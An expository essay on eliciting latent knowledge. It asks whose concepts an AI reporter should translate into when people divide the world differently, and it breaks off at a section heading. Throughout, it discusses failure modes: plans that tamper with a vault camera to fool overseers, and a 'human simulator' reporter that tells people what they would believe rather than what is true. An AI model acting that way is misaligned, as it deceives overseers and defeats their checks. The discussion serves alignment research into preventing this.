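# Whose concepts a latent-knowledge reporter should translate into when people divide the world differently

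## What a latent-knowledge reporter is meant to do

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model trained to forecast events may contain information about the world that never appears in its forecasts. ELK is the problem of training such a model to answer questions about that information honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Most of the vocabulary comes from that report and is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, describes the problem using the 2021 report's contrast between two kinds of answerer.

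An honest answer is of little use unless it is in terms the questioner understands. So any solution to ELK involves translating whatever a model uses to represent the world into human concepts. The 2021 report mostly treats human concepts as a single set, but people do not all divide the world in the same way, which raises the question of whose concepts the reporter should translate into.

### The vault and the diamond

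Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators (the machinery that opens, closes and moves things). No human can work out how to operate all of it against a clever thief, so an AI system operates it while the owner watches through a camera.

This system is built around the *predictor*, a model that has learned how the world works. It takes an initial stretch of camera video and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. Humans watch predicted videos and judge how good each one looks. A second model learns to imitate those judgments, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose predicted video scores best.

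The scores are unreliable because they depend only on the video. An action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, also produces a good-looking video, and a strong enough search may well find one. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but insufficient, because they want a method that works in the worst case, and because adding sensor after sensor to protect a diamond from its own security system seems unstable to them.

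The predictor, however, predicted the video correctly. If it forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, then its internal computation must contain some trace of the tampering. This trace is the latent knowledge. The proposal is to attach a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers human questions from its internal state. The reporter should answer "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" whenever the predictor has inferred that the diamond is gone. That answer is enough for the humans to reject the plan, even if they don't understand how the theft worked.

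Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, and the obvious source is easy cases. A weak AI could operate the vault, so that its plans are simple and any tampering is blatant, and humans could label what happened. Researchers hope that a reporter trained on these cases will keep answering honestly in cases that no human can follow.

### Two Bayes nets, two reporters

To test that hope on paper, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's value depends directly only on its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these pieces together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

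P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of all the others. The predictor fixes the first stretch of video and the actions, then computes a distribution over everything else in its net, from the voltage on a wire to the second stretch of video. The human has a different net, with nodes such as "where the diamond is". A human labeller sees both stretches of video and the actions, infers values for these nodes, and uses the relevant ones to answer a question.

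Christiano and colleagues admit that no real neural network reasons this neatly. The simplification is still useful because a predictor could work this way, and a training method meant for the worst case must work for that predictor too.

Now there are two reporters to compare. Write *z* for the variables in the predictor's net and *h* for those in the human's. The *direct translator* computes each human variable as a function of the predictor's variables, hᵢ = fᵢ(z). Suppose the predictor has one node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The function then runs through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human node to the option that covers that point. The *human simulator* ignores almost all of *z*. It takes only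 the video, the actions and the predicted video, and it computes what a human would conclude from them:

P_human(h | first video, actions, predicted second video)

The direct translator fills in what the human should believe, and the human simulator fills in what the human would believe after watching.

The direct translator and the simulator give the same answers on the easy cases in the training data, because a human watching the video reaches the right conclusion. Both therefore get the same loss (the error score that training reduces). If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The two reporters give different answers about a theft that no human could detect on video. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the search procedure relies on the simulator, it again rewards plans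 that fool the camera.

Another idea for making training favour the translator is to penalise complexity, but for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator instead. A simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world plus a way of doing inference in it, so its size depends only on the human's net. A translator needs only the functions that define human concepts in the predictor's terms, but these get longer with every layer between the human's picture of the world and the predictor's, say from rigid bodies down to molecules, atoms and fields. In the report, penalties on computing time and checks for consistency across many inputs do somewhat better, but none of them works in the worst case.

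A more basic gap is that Christiano and colleagues, as they say in a footnote, have no precise way to specify what the functions fᵢ should do, or even why they should exist. Informally, they picture the predictor's net and the human's net each corresponding to reality in some way that makes its predictions good. Translation then goes from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human's net. Because the second step uses a particular human's net, the functions may differ from one human to another.

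### Ontology identification and the single human model

In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things, kinds and properties that a person or a model uses to represent a domain. Christiano and colleagues use the term *ontology identification* for a special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's model, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. They credit earlier work on the problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment organisation.

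Their examples of mismatch fall roughly into three groups. The textbook case, which they find helpful to picture but unlikely to happen, is a difference in basic physics. Humans think in terms of rigid bodies and simple fluids while the AI represents atoms and empty space, or humans use the standard model of particle physics while the AI represents vibrating strings. In the second group, the AI's concepts are higher-level than human ones. An AI might forecast the long-run course of a society from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. The third group, which they call "messy", worries them most. In these cases the model's internal workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not amount to anything a human would recognise as an abstraction. They think large language models already give some reason for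 this worry, since researchers who look inside find some structures they recognise and many they do not.

Each of these examples contrasts the AI with humans as a single group, and so does ARC's wording. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and "a human's model", and the report refers throughout to "the human Bayes net".

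In one place, Christiano and colleagues do distinguish between two humans. To get labels that an onlooker could not have supplied, they consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator's labels then count against a reporter that copies the observer. But the two people share the same concepts, represented by the same Bayes net, and differ only in which weaknesses they thought of. If the operator explained the trick, the observer would understand it. A bad reporter can therefore pass the training by doing the best possible inference in this shared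 net and checking all hundred weaknesses, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

A footnote to this part of the report explicitly states the assumption that all humans use the same Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues add that if people understand different things, one can collect labels from many of them and have each person label the cases they understand. "The human Bayes net" then stands for "some kind of informal combination of all of the models". They do not spell out the combination, and they do not think it changes the basic picture.

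The combination is easy to imagine when people know about different things. A gemmologist labels the questions about the stone, and an electrician labels the ones about the wiring. It is harder to imagine when two people each have a node called "tampering" but the two nodes track different events. The footnote doesn't cover this case.

### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to what they call *narrow elicitation*. The reporter has to answer a question only if the question already means something to the human who asks it and its right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. It doesn't have to settle disputes about definitions or teach new concepts. Humans may even have no way to ask about some important events, and the reporter may attribute these to chance.

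A latent-knowledge reporter is meant to get clear cases right, but not necessarily marginal ones. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, that is clearly robbery. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, people could argue about whether it was robbery, so a reporter that gets this case "wrong" has not failed.

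The reporter is mainly meant to give the causal history behind an observation. A human who sees a healthy-looking person on camera assumes that the person went about a normal day and a working camera recorded it. Many other explanations would fit the same picture, such as a false data feed, a film played in front of the lens, an automaton, or an actor. The reporter must distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these, but it need not say which of the others is true. Four borderline cases show how this is supposed to work.

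Suppose an AI represents the world as fields in constant flux, while its overseers think of solid objects that stay put. The overseers ask whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. The AI should answer yes, because in the human model the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone swapped the chair for a carefully chosen lookalike at 7:05, the statement "nothing has happened to the chair" would be plainly false. If they instead replaced it one small piece at a time, people might disagree about whether it is still "the same" chair, but that statement would be just as false.

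Suppose the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the reporter to answer that miasma was present, since something real lies behind the pattern that leads humans to speak of miasma. If someone had instead poisoned the guests, the right answer would be that there was no miasma, even though the overseers would infer it. But they would never accept a miasma case as proof that a method had failed. The human notion is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and what the reporter should do with it is more a question for philosophy than for machine learning.

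Suppose someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. The reporter must get the object's history right when the human keeps asking why, but it does not have to settle which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual. There is no ambiguity about that plant. A strawberry assembled from atoms has no such history, and the reporter must not invent one.

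In one thought experiment, Bob has tiny machines among his neurons. When Alice asks him for a random number and the machines push him towards 7, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because humans have no better one to begin with. When she asks for the capital of France and a machine computes "Paris" and moves his neurons to say it, the explanation "he learned it at school" is wrong, because humans do have a model of why Bob would answer as he did, and it no longer fits.

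There are two reasons for setting such cases aside. The first is that every training strategy Christiano and colleagues had examined already failed on clear cases like the stolen diamond, so an argument about strawberries would add nothing yet. A strategy with no clear failures would be a large step forward, even if it handled marginal cases poorly.

The second is an argument that narrow answers may be enough for safety. On this view, a good future is a bit like the diamond in the vault. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their later selves. If it ever becomes ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and nobody needs to resolve the ambiguity correctly. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches a chain of delegation to show how this could work. I judge only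 which of my possible selves tomorrow I would trust to decide, using mundane facts such as whether that person has eaten and is unharmed. Tomorrow's self picks a successor in the same way, and after many such steps the last delegate understands enough to judge the far future. The paper acknowledges that a chain like this could go astray in ways that narrow questions would not reveal, for instance through an advertisement designed to shift someone's values over five years, and expresses the hope that other methods can deal with that kind of manipulation. It says the sketch, which involves a single human, should carry over almost word for word to a firm, a bureaucracy or a group of friends, but this leaves open what happens when the members disagree about which cases are ambiguous.

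### A theorem that assumes shared variables

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It models the environment as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. The developers can observe some variables, and the rest are latent. In the paper's running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. No instrument records sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it, and the reward cannot depend on it directly.

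They define honesty relative to the agent's own model of the world. An answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if no other value ŷ is more probable in that model, given what the agent observes:

P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = ŷ | observations) for every ŷ

Their main theorem assumes that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess about the truth, and that the evaluator makes mistakes, but only outside the training distributions. Under these assumptions, a training strategy that doesn't favor any particular agent among those that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest.

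This is the old worry about the human simulator, now proved and extended to non-human evaluators. Because of its indifference condition, the theorem covers only strategies that select agents by their behaviour in training. It does not rule out a method that prefers the honest agent on other grounds, such as evidence from inside the network.

Friedl and colleagues' assumptions bear more on whose concepts to use than their result does. They assume that the real environment and the agent's model contain the same variables. Each variable has a unique name, and asking a question means picking one of those names. They acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make it difficult even to define ELK for advanced systems. Their assumptions leave open what would count as an honest answer about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

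The same problem can arise before any AI is involved. If one developer uses "sport" for strenuous activities and another uses it for contests with rules, the question "Is hiking a sport?" doesn't refer to a single variable. The definition of honesty then can't be applied until somebody specifies which developer is asking.

### Four ways in which two people can differ

Saying that people "have different concepts" can mean several things, which place quite different demands on a reporter. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, met this problem while building expert systems, programs that give advice based on the knowledge of human specialists. When they questioned several specialists in one field, they found they had to compare terms and distinctions separately. Two experts might use the same term for the same distinction, different terms for the same distinction, or the same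 term for different distinctions, or they might differ in both. Shaw and Gaines warned against forcing a false consensus on the group in the belief that some correct terminology must exist.

The mildest difference is in the word people use. One person says "sofa" and another says "couch" for the same piece of furniture. A reporter that serves both needs only a list of synonyms. It is more awkward when people share a word and so fail to notice that they apply it differently. That can happen in at least three ways.

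People may differ in where a category ends. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) gives the example of one person who calls a woman tall from 175 centimetres and another who requires 180. Both would rank any group of women in the same order and would disagree only about the cutoff. A reporter could avoid this difference by giving the height.

People may also differ in *which things they group as alike*. Someone who thinks of sport as physical exertion will group hiking with rowing and leave out darts, while someone who thinks first of rules and competition will include darts and leave out hiking. Moving a cut-off cannot reconcile them, because they rank the activities in different orders. Verheyen and Storms used this test to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They asked 250 psychology students which of 24 items counted as sports, and a statistical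 model with two groups, each with its own ordering, fitted the answers better than a model with one group. The groups were almost equal in size, and hiking and darts were among the items that divided them. A reporter would need two separate functions of the predictor's state here, both called "sport".

Finally, people may differ in the theory that explains the grouping. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories of what the dial does. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory, which engineers regard as wrong. The theory a person holds also determines what else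 they class with a thermostat. Bill, who explained the valve theory most clearly, named a car's gas pedal, an electric mixer and a tap.

Bill and a neighbour who holds the feedback theory would agree that the object on the wall is a thermostat and that it reads 68, but they would act differently in a cold house. Bill might turn the dial far up to warm the rooms faster. The neighbour might not, because on the feedback theory the furnace has a single speed and a higher setting only makes it run longer. If Bill asks a reporter how much harder the furnace is working at 85 than at 68, the question is clear to him, but nothing in the neighbour's model corresponds to the amount he is asking about. A reporter translating for both of them faces a problem much like the miasma case, with both theories in use on the same street.

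## When one mind's concepts can be computed from another's

Philosophers argued about mismatches like the one between Bill and his neighbour long before anyone proposed a latent-knowledge reporter. W. V. O. Quine held that no fact settles which translation between two speakers is correct. Donald Davidson held that nobody can make sense of a mind whose concepts differ completely from ours. Neither stated the conditions under which one person's concepts can be worked out from another's, but alignment researchers have since proved theorems about those conditions.

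### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other animals, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker assents. A second linguist writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is an undetached part of one, so the same assents and dissents support both translations. The linguists can't settle the question by pointing at the ear, then the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the words they take to mean "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

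Quine concludes that no translation is uniquely right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his conclusion rests on two premises. The first is physicalism, here the view that a question has an answer only if the physical facts fix it. The second is that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about observable behaviour, meaning what a speaker is disposed to assent to or dissent from.

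Quine's broader argument starts from underdetermination, the idea that whole theories can differ in their unobservable parts and still fit all possible observations equally well. Two linguists may share a theory of the world and match all of a speaker's observation sentences with their own. One can still credit the speaker with the theory the linguists share, while the other credits the speaker with a rival that has the same observable consequences. The two translations can then disagree about whether a given sentence is true.

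Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines theories in every science, not just in translation. The evidence in physics is always compatible with more than one theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that choosing a physical theory settles the facts about tables, whereas translation stays open even after that choice. This reply depends on his premise that only observable behaviour determines meaning. If facts inside a speaker's head also bear on meaning, two translations can fit all the behaviour and one of them can still be wrong. Critics including John Searle add that Quine's argument also applies to a speaker's own language, so her words would have no definite meaning even for her.

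A latent-knowledge reporter has more evidence than Quine's linguist, because it reads the predictor's internal state. Its evidence about human concepts is mostly the kind Quine allowed, since a label is a kind of assent. Much of the ambiguity he found in that evidence wouldn't make the reporter's answers wrong. For example, a reporter that takes "rabbit" to mean an undetached rabbit part still gives the right answer to "Is there a rabbit in the hutch?" The students who disagreed about whether darts is a sport differ in a way that does change their answers, and we can't infer from Quine's argument how common such differences are.

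### Davidson's case against wholly different concepts

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that people might organise experience in ways that can't be translated. He tied concepts to language, so that two people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages resist translation into each other. A wholly different scheme would then be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we can't translate. We could make sense of such a language only if we understood truth apart from translation, and Davidson thought we do not.

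His reason was a test that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For each sentence *s* of the language in question, the theory must imply a statement of this form:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

In the schema "*s* is true if and only if *p*", *p* is the sentence *s* itself or, if *s* is in a foreign language, its translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thought this test, which relies on translation, captures our best understanding of what truth is. If he is right, nobody has grounds to call an untranslatable language mostly true.

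That leaves languages that are only partly untranslatable. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. Davidson thought the interpreter could start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, a policy known as charity. Disagreements make sense only against that background of agreement, and no general principle determines whether a given disagreement comes from a difference in beliefs or in concepts. In his example, a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a "yawl", which is a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. He may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently from you.

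People who train a reporter face the same choice whenever a label looks wrong. A labeller who writes "no tampering" under a video of tampering may have missed it, or may use "tampering" to mean something narrower. Trainers would want to correct a mistake but keep a different usage, and they can't tell which it is from the label alone.

The best-known objection comes from Thomas Nagel, who argues that since people whose mental age stays at nine cannot grasp some of our concepts, there could be beings with concepts that we cannot grasp. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this explains why the idea of ungraspable concepts is natural but does not answer the reasons philosophers have given against it. Edward instead describes a child who knows the rules of chess and hears that a player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every concept in the explanation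 but still cannot follow it. A reporter could fail its users in the same way, with answers that use only their concepts but combine them in ways too intricate to understand. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) challenges Davidson's inference directly, arguing that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language is translatable.

Davidson's argument gives no assurance that a reporter can translate the AI's concepts into ours. An AI that predicts camera video need not speak a language or hold any sentence true, so we cannot rely on the principle of charity to interpret it. Between people, the argument gives assurance only against large-scale failures of translation. Davidson allowed that one language may have a simple term whose extension (the set of things it applies to) matches that of no term in another. He thought we can recognise such a failure because the two languages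 match in most other respects.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They start from Quine's underdetermination problem, which is that models can make identical predictions but have entirely different internal structures. Their opening question covers humans and AI, and "humans from different cultures".

In their set-up, two agents called Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The environment has at least two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, such as what happens in two places or at two times. Each model also has a latent variable Λ, a quantity that the model uses to explain the observations but does not observe directly. Alice and Bob must give the same probabilities to every combination of observations:

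P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Wentworth and Lorell call this agreement on observables. They also require *mediation*, which means that each agent's latent explains everything that connects the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls. Once you know the bias, earlier rolls tell you nothing more about later ones.

The remaining condition is *redundancy*, which means that the latent can be read off each part alone:

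Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can tell the colour from any one patch. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because you can find it by measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas. It satisfies mediation because, once you know it, you can learn nothing about the motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

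By Theorem 1, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the mediator, and this includes the value of Λ′, because either part reveals it. To prove the exact case, fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value.

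A natural latent therefore carries the least information of any mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It also carries the most information of any redundant quantity. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each can compute the other's from their own.

By Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural, provided that both models meet the agreement and mediation requirements. The "if" half follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in either case, so she must be able to determine it from each part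 alone, which is redundancy.

Real observations are noisy, so the theorems also come in approximate versions, with errors in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). The mediation error measures how far the true distribution is from one in which mediation holds exactly. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. For two parts, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is at most

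mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In the paper's worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does it again. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, which is uncertain only when the bias is close to one half. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. This bound weakens as the number of parts grows, so dividing 1,000 die rolls into the first 500 and the last 500 gives a much better bound than treating each roll as its own part.

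Christiano and colleagues had no explanation for why functions from the predictor's variables to the human's should exist. Natural latents provide one for some concepts. If the predictor's variables explain everything that two observable parts of the world share, and a human concept can be determined from either part alone, then there is a function from the predictor's variables to that concept. The function may still be too large to learn, and someone has to work out which human words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

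### Ana's bowls and Ben's bowls

Suppose a collection of vessels has width-to-height ratios spread evenly between 1 and 2. Ana calls a vessel a bowl if its ratio is above 1.3, and Ben calls it a bowl if its ratio is above 1.5. Two cameras each take a slightly grainy picture of every vessel. Either picture is sharp enough to measure the ratio, and the pictures have nothing else in common.

An AI that tracks the ratio can give both people's answers without error. Ana's answer is a poorer guide to Ben's. When she says that a vessel is not a bowl, which happens 30% of the time, he is certain to agree. When she says that it is one, he agrees in only five cases out of seven. Writing h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p, the averages are:

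Uncertainty about Ben's answer, given Ana's = 0.7 × h(5/7) ≈ 0.60 bits

Uncertainty about Ana's answer, given Ben's = 0.5 × h(2/5) ≈ 0.49 bits

Before anyone hears from Ana, Ben's answer is worth exactly one bit, so hers removes only about 0.40 of it.

Theorem 1 explains the difference. The ratio mediates between the two pictures, and each person's verdict can be determined from either picture, so the ratio determines both verdicts. So does any other latent that explains everything the pictures share, so an AI with quite alien internal variables could still serve both people. Ana's verdict is not a mediator, because even if you know that she calls a vessel a bowl, you can still infer from a ratio of 1.9 in one picture that the other will show 1.9. The theorem therefore gives no way to compute Ben's verdict from hers, and the entropy figures confirm that no function can.

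Ana and Ben can still understand each other. Both can see the vessels, and Ana could learn to predict Ben perfectly once he tells her his cutoff. Davidson allowed for this situation, where a shared background lets people state exactly how their words fail to match. But they cannot convert each other's one-word answers. If a reporter tells Ben only that the vessel is a bowl in Ana's sense, he cannot work out whether it is a bowl in his own. And when someone just asks "Is it a bowl?", the reporter could compute either of two good functions of the ratio, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

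A translation can also exist but be hard to use. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's ontology as a function that assigns strengths to a list of features for each course of events. They show that a model's features can stand in for the person's if a linear translation between them fits the person's beliefs about observations. In a linear translation, each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features. A model whose only feature is the ratio fails this test for Ana, since no multiple of the ratio jumps from 0 to 1 at 1.3. A model with separate features for "above 1.1", "above 1.2" and so on would pass for both Ana and Ben. So whether a simple reporter can serve two people depends partly on how finely the model divides the range between them.

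### How much convergence the evidence shows

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds in the same environment usually arrive at largely similar concepts. Their evidence about humans is that language works at all, and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore have mostly worked out what a word could refer to before they hear it.

But language would work for Ana and Ben too. They agree about 80% of the vessels and might talk for years without noticing that they disagree about the rest. The students who disagreed about darts might do the same. Successful conversation rules out very large differences between people's concepts, but moderate ones could easily go unnoticed.

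The speed of word learning is stronger evidence, but it concerns a different question. A child who hears "bowl" three times does not take it to mean the table or the time of day, so learners must share a short list of likely meanings. Three vessels with ratios of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 are equally good examples of what Ana means and of what Ben means. The child can learn from a few clear examples that the word is about the shape of vessels without learning where the boundary lies.

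The rest of the evidence is about AI. Wentworth and Lorell note that researchers find many human-interpretable structures in neural networks, and that different networks seem to converge on similar representations. These findings are relevant to whether a predictor would have human concepts at all, but they are weak evidence about differences between people, because a network trained on many people's text and pictures could represent both Ana's boundary and Ben's.

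Applied to two people from different cultures, the paper's claim is that if they make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and their concepts explain what connects those parts, then either person can ensure a robust translation by using a natural latent. Only observation can establish whether people meet those conditions in a given domain.

### Where the theorems give no guarantee

Bill and his neighbour do not meet these conditions. Let X₁ be the thermostat setting and X₂ the temperature of a cold room ten minutes later. Bill expects a higher setting to warm the room faster, and his neighbour does not. They give different probabilities to the same observations, so the theorems do not apply to this pair of variables. The theorems can still apply to other pairs, such as the readings of two thermometers in the hall, because the agents need to agree only about the variables in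 question. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a related account of how concepts form, would not help with the furnace either, because it also starts from agreement on a few observable variables, as *Condensation and relevance* notes.

Another difficulty is that concepts can depend on people's purposes. The pictures of the vessels don't determine whether the cutoff should be 1.3 or 1.5. Ana may have chosen hers because she likes to eat soup from anything wider. Similarly, gardeners call a plant a weed because they don't want it where it is, so the same plant may be a weed in one garden and a crop in the next. A predictor that models the gardeners as well as the plants may have enough information to classify the plant in both gardens, but the reporter then has to identify whose garden the question is about.

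Some domains have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts share no other information. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition. Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but a father's height doesn't determine anything about his son's with certainty. Alice could use the father's height as her latent and Bob could use the son's. Both would predict the pair of heights equally well, but neither could compute the other's latent from their own.

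Nobody knows how often human categories are in this position. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Their examples are mostly gases, coins, dice and other physical or statistical systems, and they do not work through a category that people dispute.

### Carrying a concept into new situations

Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, argues that it is not enough to consider concepts as they are now, as this report has done so far. Designers of a latent-knowledge reporter hope to avoid teaching it what people value, so they train it on factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and leave the decision about the plan to humans. But a plan may lead to situations so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. Miles claims that how people revise them depends on their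 values. Because the designers deliberately leave values out of the dataset, the reporter cannot learn from it how the concepts would change.

Alignment researchers more often emphasise the opposite dependence, of values on concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people's values apply to latent variables in their model of the world rather than to the position of every atom. If Miles is also right that concepts depend on values, nobody can finish learning the concepts before adding the values.

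The longer *Implications of automated ontology identification* illustrates the claim with a paragliding event. The organisers sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably fit this person in in several ways, and they chose among them according to their goals.

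The same write-up uses this point to argue that a certain kind of training method cannot exist. The method would train a reporter on a limited set of easy cases and guarantee that it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. One could add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again. If suitable predictors could always be found, this process would not stop until the reporter answered every case correctly, including those where people would first have to revise their concepts. That would require information about values that could not have come from the data. The write-up presents this conclusion as a conjecture, without a formal proof. One reader objected that the argument begins by restricting itself to cases with objective answers but ends by discussing cases where the meaning of the question is in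 doubt. If those later cases were excluded from the start, the result is much less surprising.

The informal argument doesn't depend on the repeated training, but some of its premises are weaker than others. By design, the data contain no direct questions about values, but they may still contain clues. A reader suggested that if every pilot in the easy cases had both a license and experience or had neither, a system could detect this pattern and decline to judge pilots who have only one.

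The reply in the discussion was that a system needs to know people's values to recognise which differences matter. For example, robotic surgery might turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored in the same way would be as good as before. This example doesn't settle the matter, because whether the dog will be able to eat is an ordinary factual question. The owner's values give them a reason to ask it, but a good predictor would have inferred the answer.

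It is also unclear whether a reporter has to handle such situations at all. Narrow elicitation lets it leave border cases unresolved, and another reader proposed that it answer "ambiguous" and that the search look for plans with a clear "yes". According to *Implications of automated ontology identification*, knowing when to stop also requires an understanding of values. That holds if the reporter must stop in exactly the right place, but a cautious reporter could stop early and reject some good plans. The drawback is that less cautious systems could then do more than cautious ones.

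People clearly revise their concepts. Biologists, for example, redrew the boundaries of species after they came to understand genetics and natural selection. The claim that values guide such revisions is harder to assess, and the evidence so far consists of examples. The claim is most plausible when there are several equally good ways to extend a concept, as there were with the foreign pilot. When the new situation has a natural latent that matches the old concept, people with different goals might extend the concept in the same way. Miles's argument is therefore strongest in domains where Wentworth and Lorell's theorems offer no guarantee.

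In those domains, two people can agree on every case so far and disagree on the next. Suppose two organisers label pilots "qualified" or "not qualified", one out of concern about liability and the other out of concern about crashes. Their labels are identical as long as every licensed pilot is experienced and every unlicensed one is a beginner. When the foreign pilot arrives, the first organiser says "not qualified" and the second says "qualified". A reporter trained on their earlier labels could not have distinguished the two concepts.

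Neither collecting more labels of the same kind nor asking one organiser to answer for both would have helped. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a person can trust an uploaded human (a human mind running on a computer) to extend the concept "diamond" to a new physics because they share values. Two organisers with different priorities don't have that reason to trust each other, however long their labels have matched.

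## How experts and novices sort the same things

The two organisers and their pilots are invented, but psychologists and anthropologists have studied how real people divide a domain they know well. They have asked physicists, landscapers and anglers to classify a set of things, and asked less experienced people or experts of another kind to classify the same set. The groups usually agree on more than they disagree on. Where they disagree, they may have different concepts, or they may have the same concepts but think of different ones first. The distinction matters for a latent-knowledge reporter because people who share a concept don't need separate translations of it.

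### Piles of cards and unfamiliar diseases

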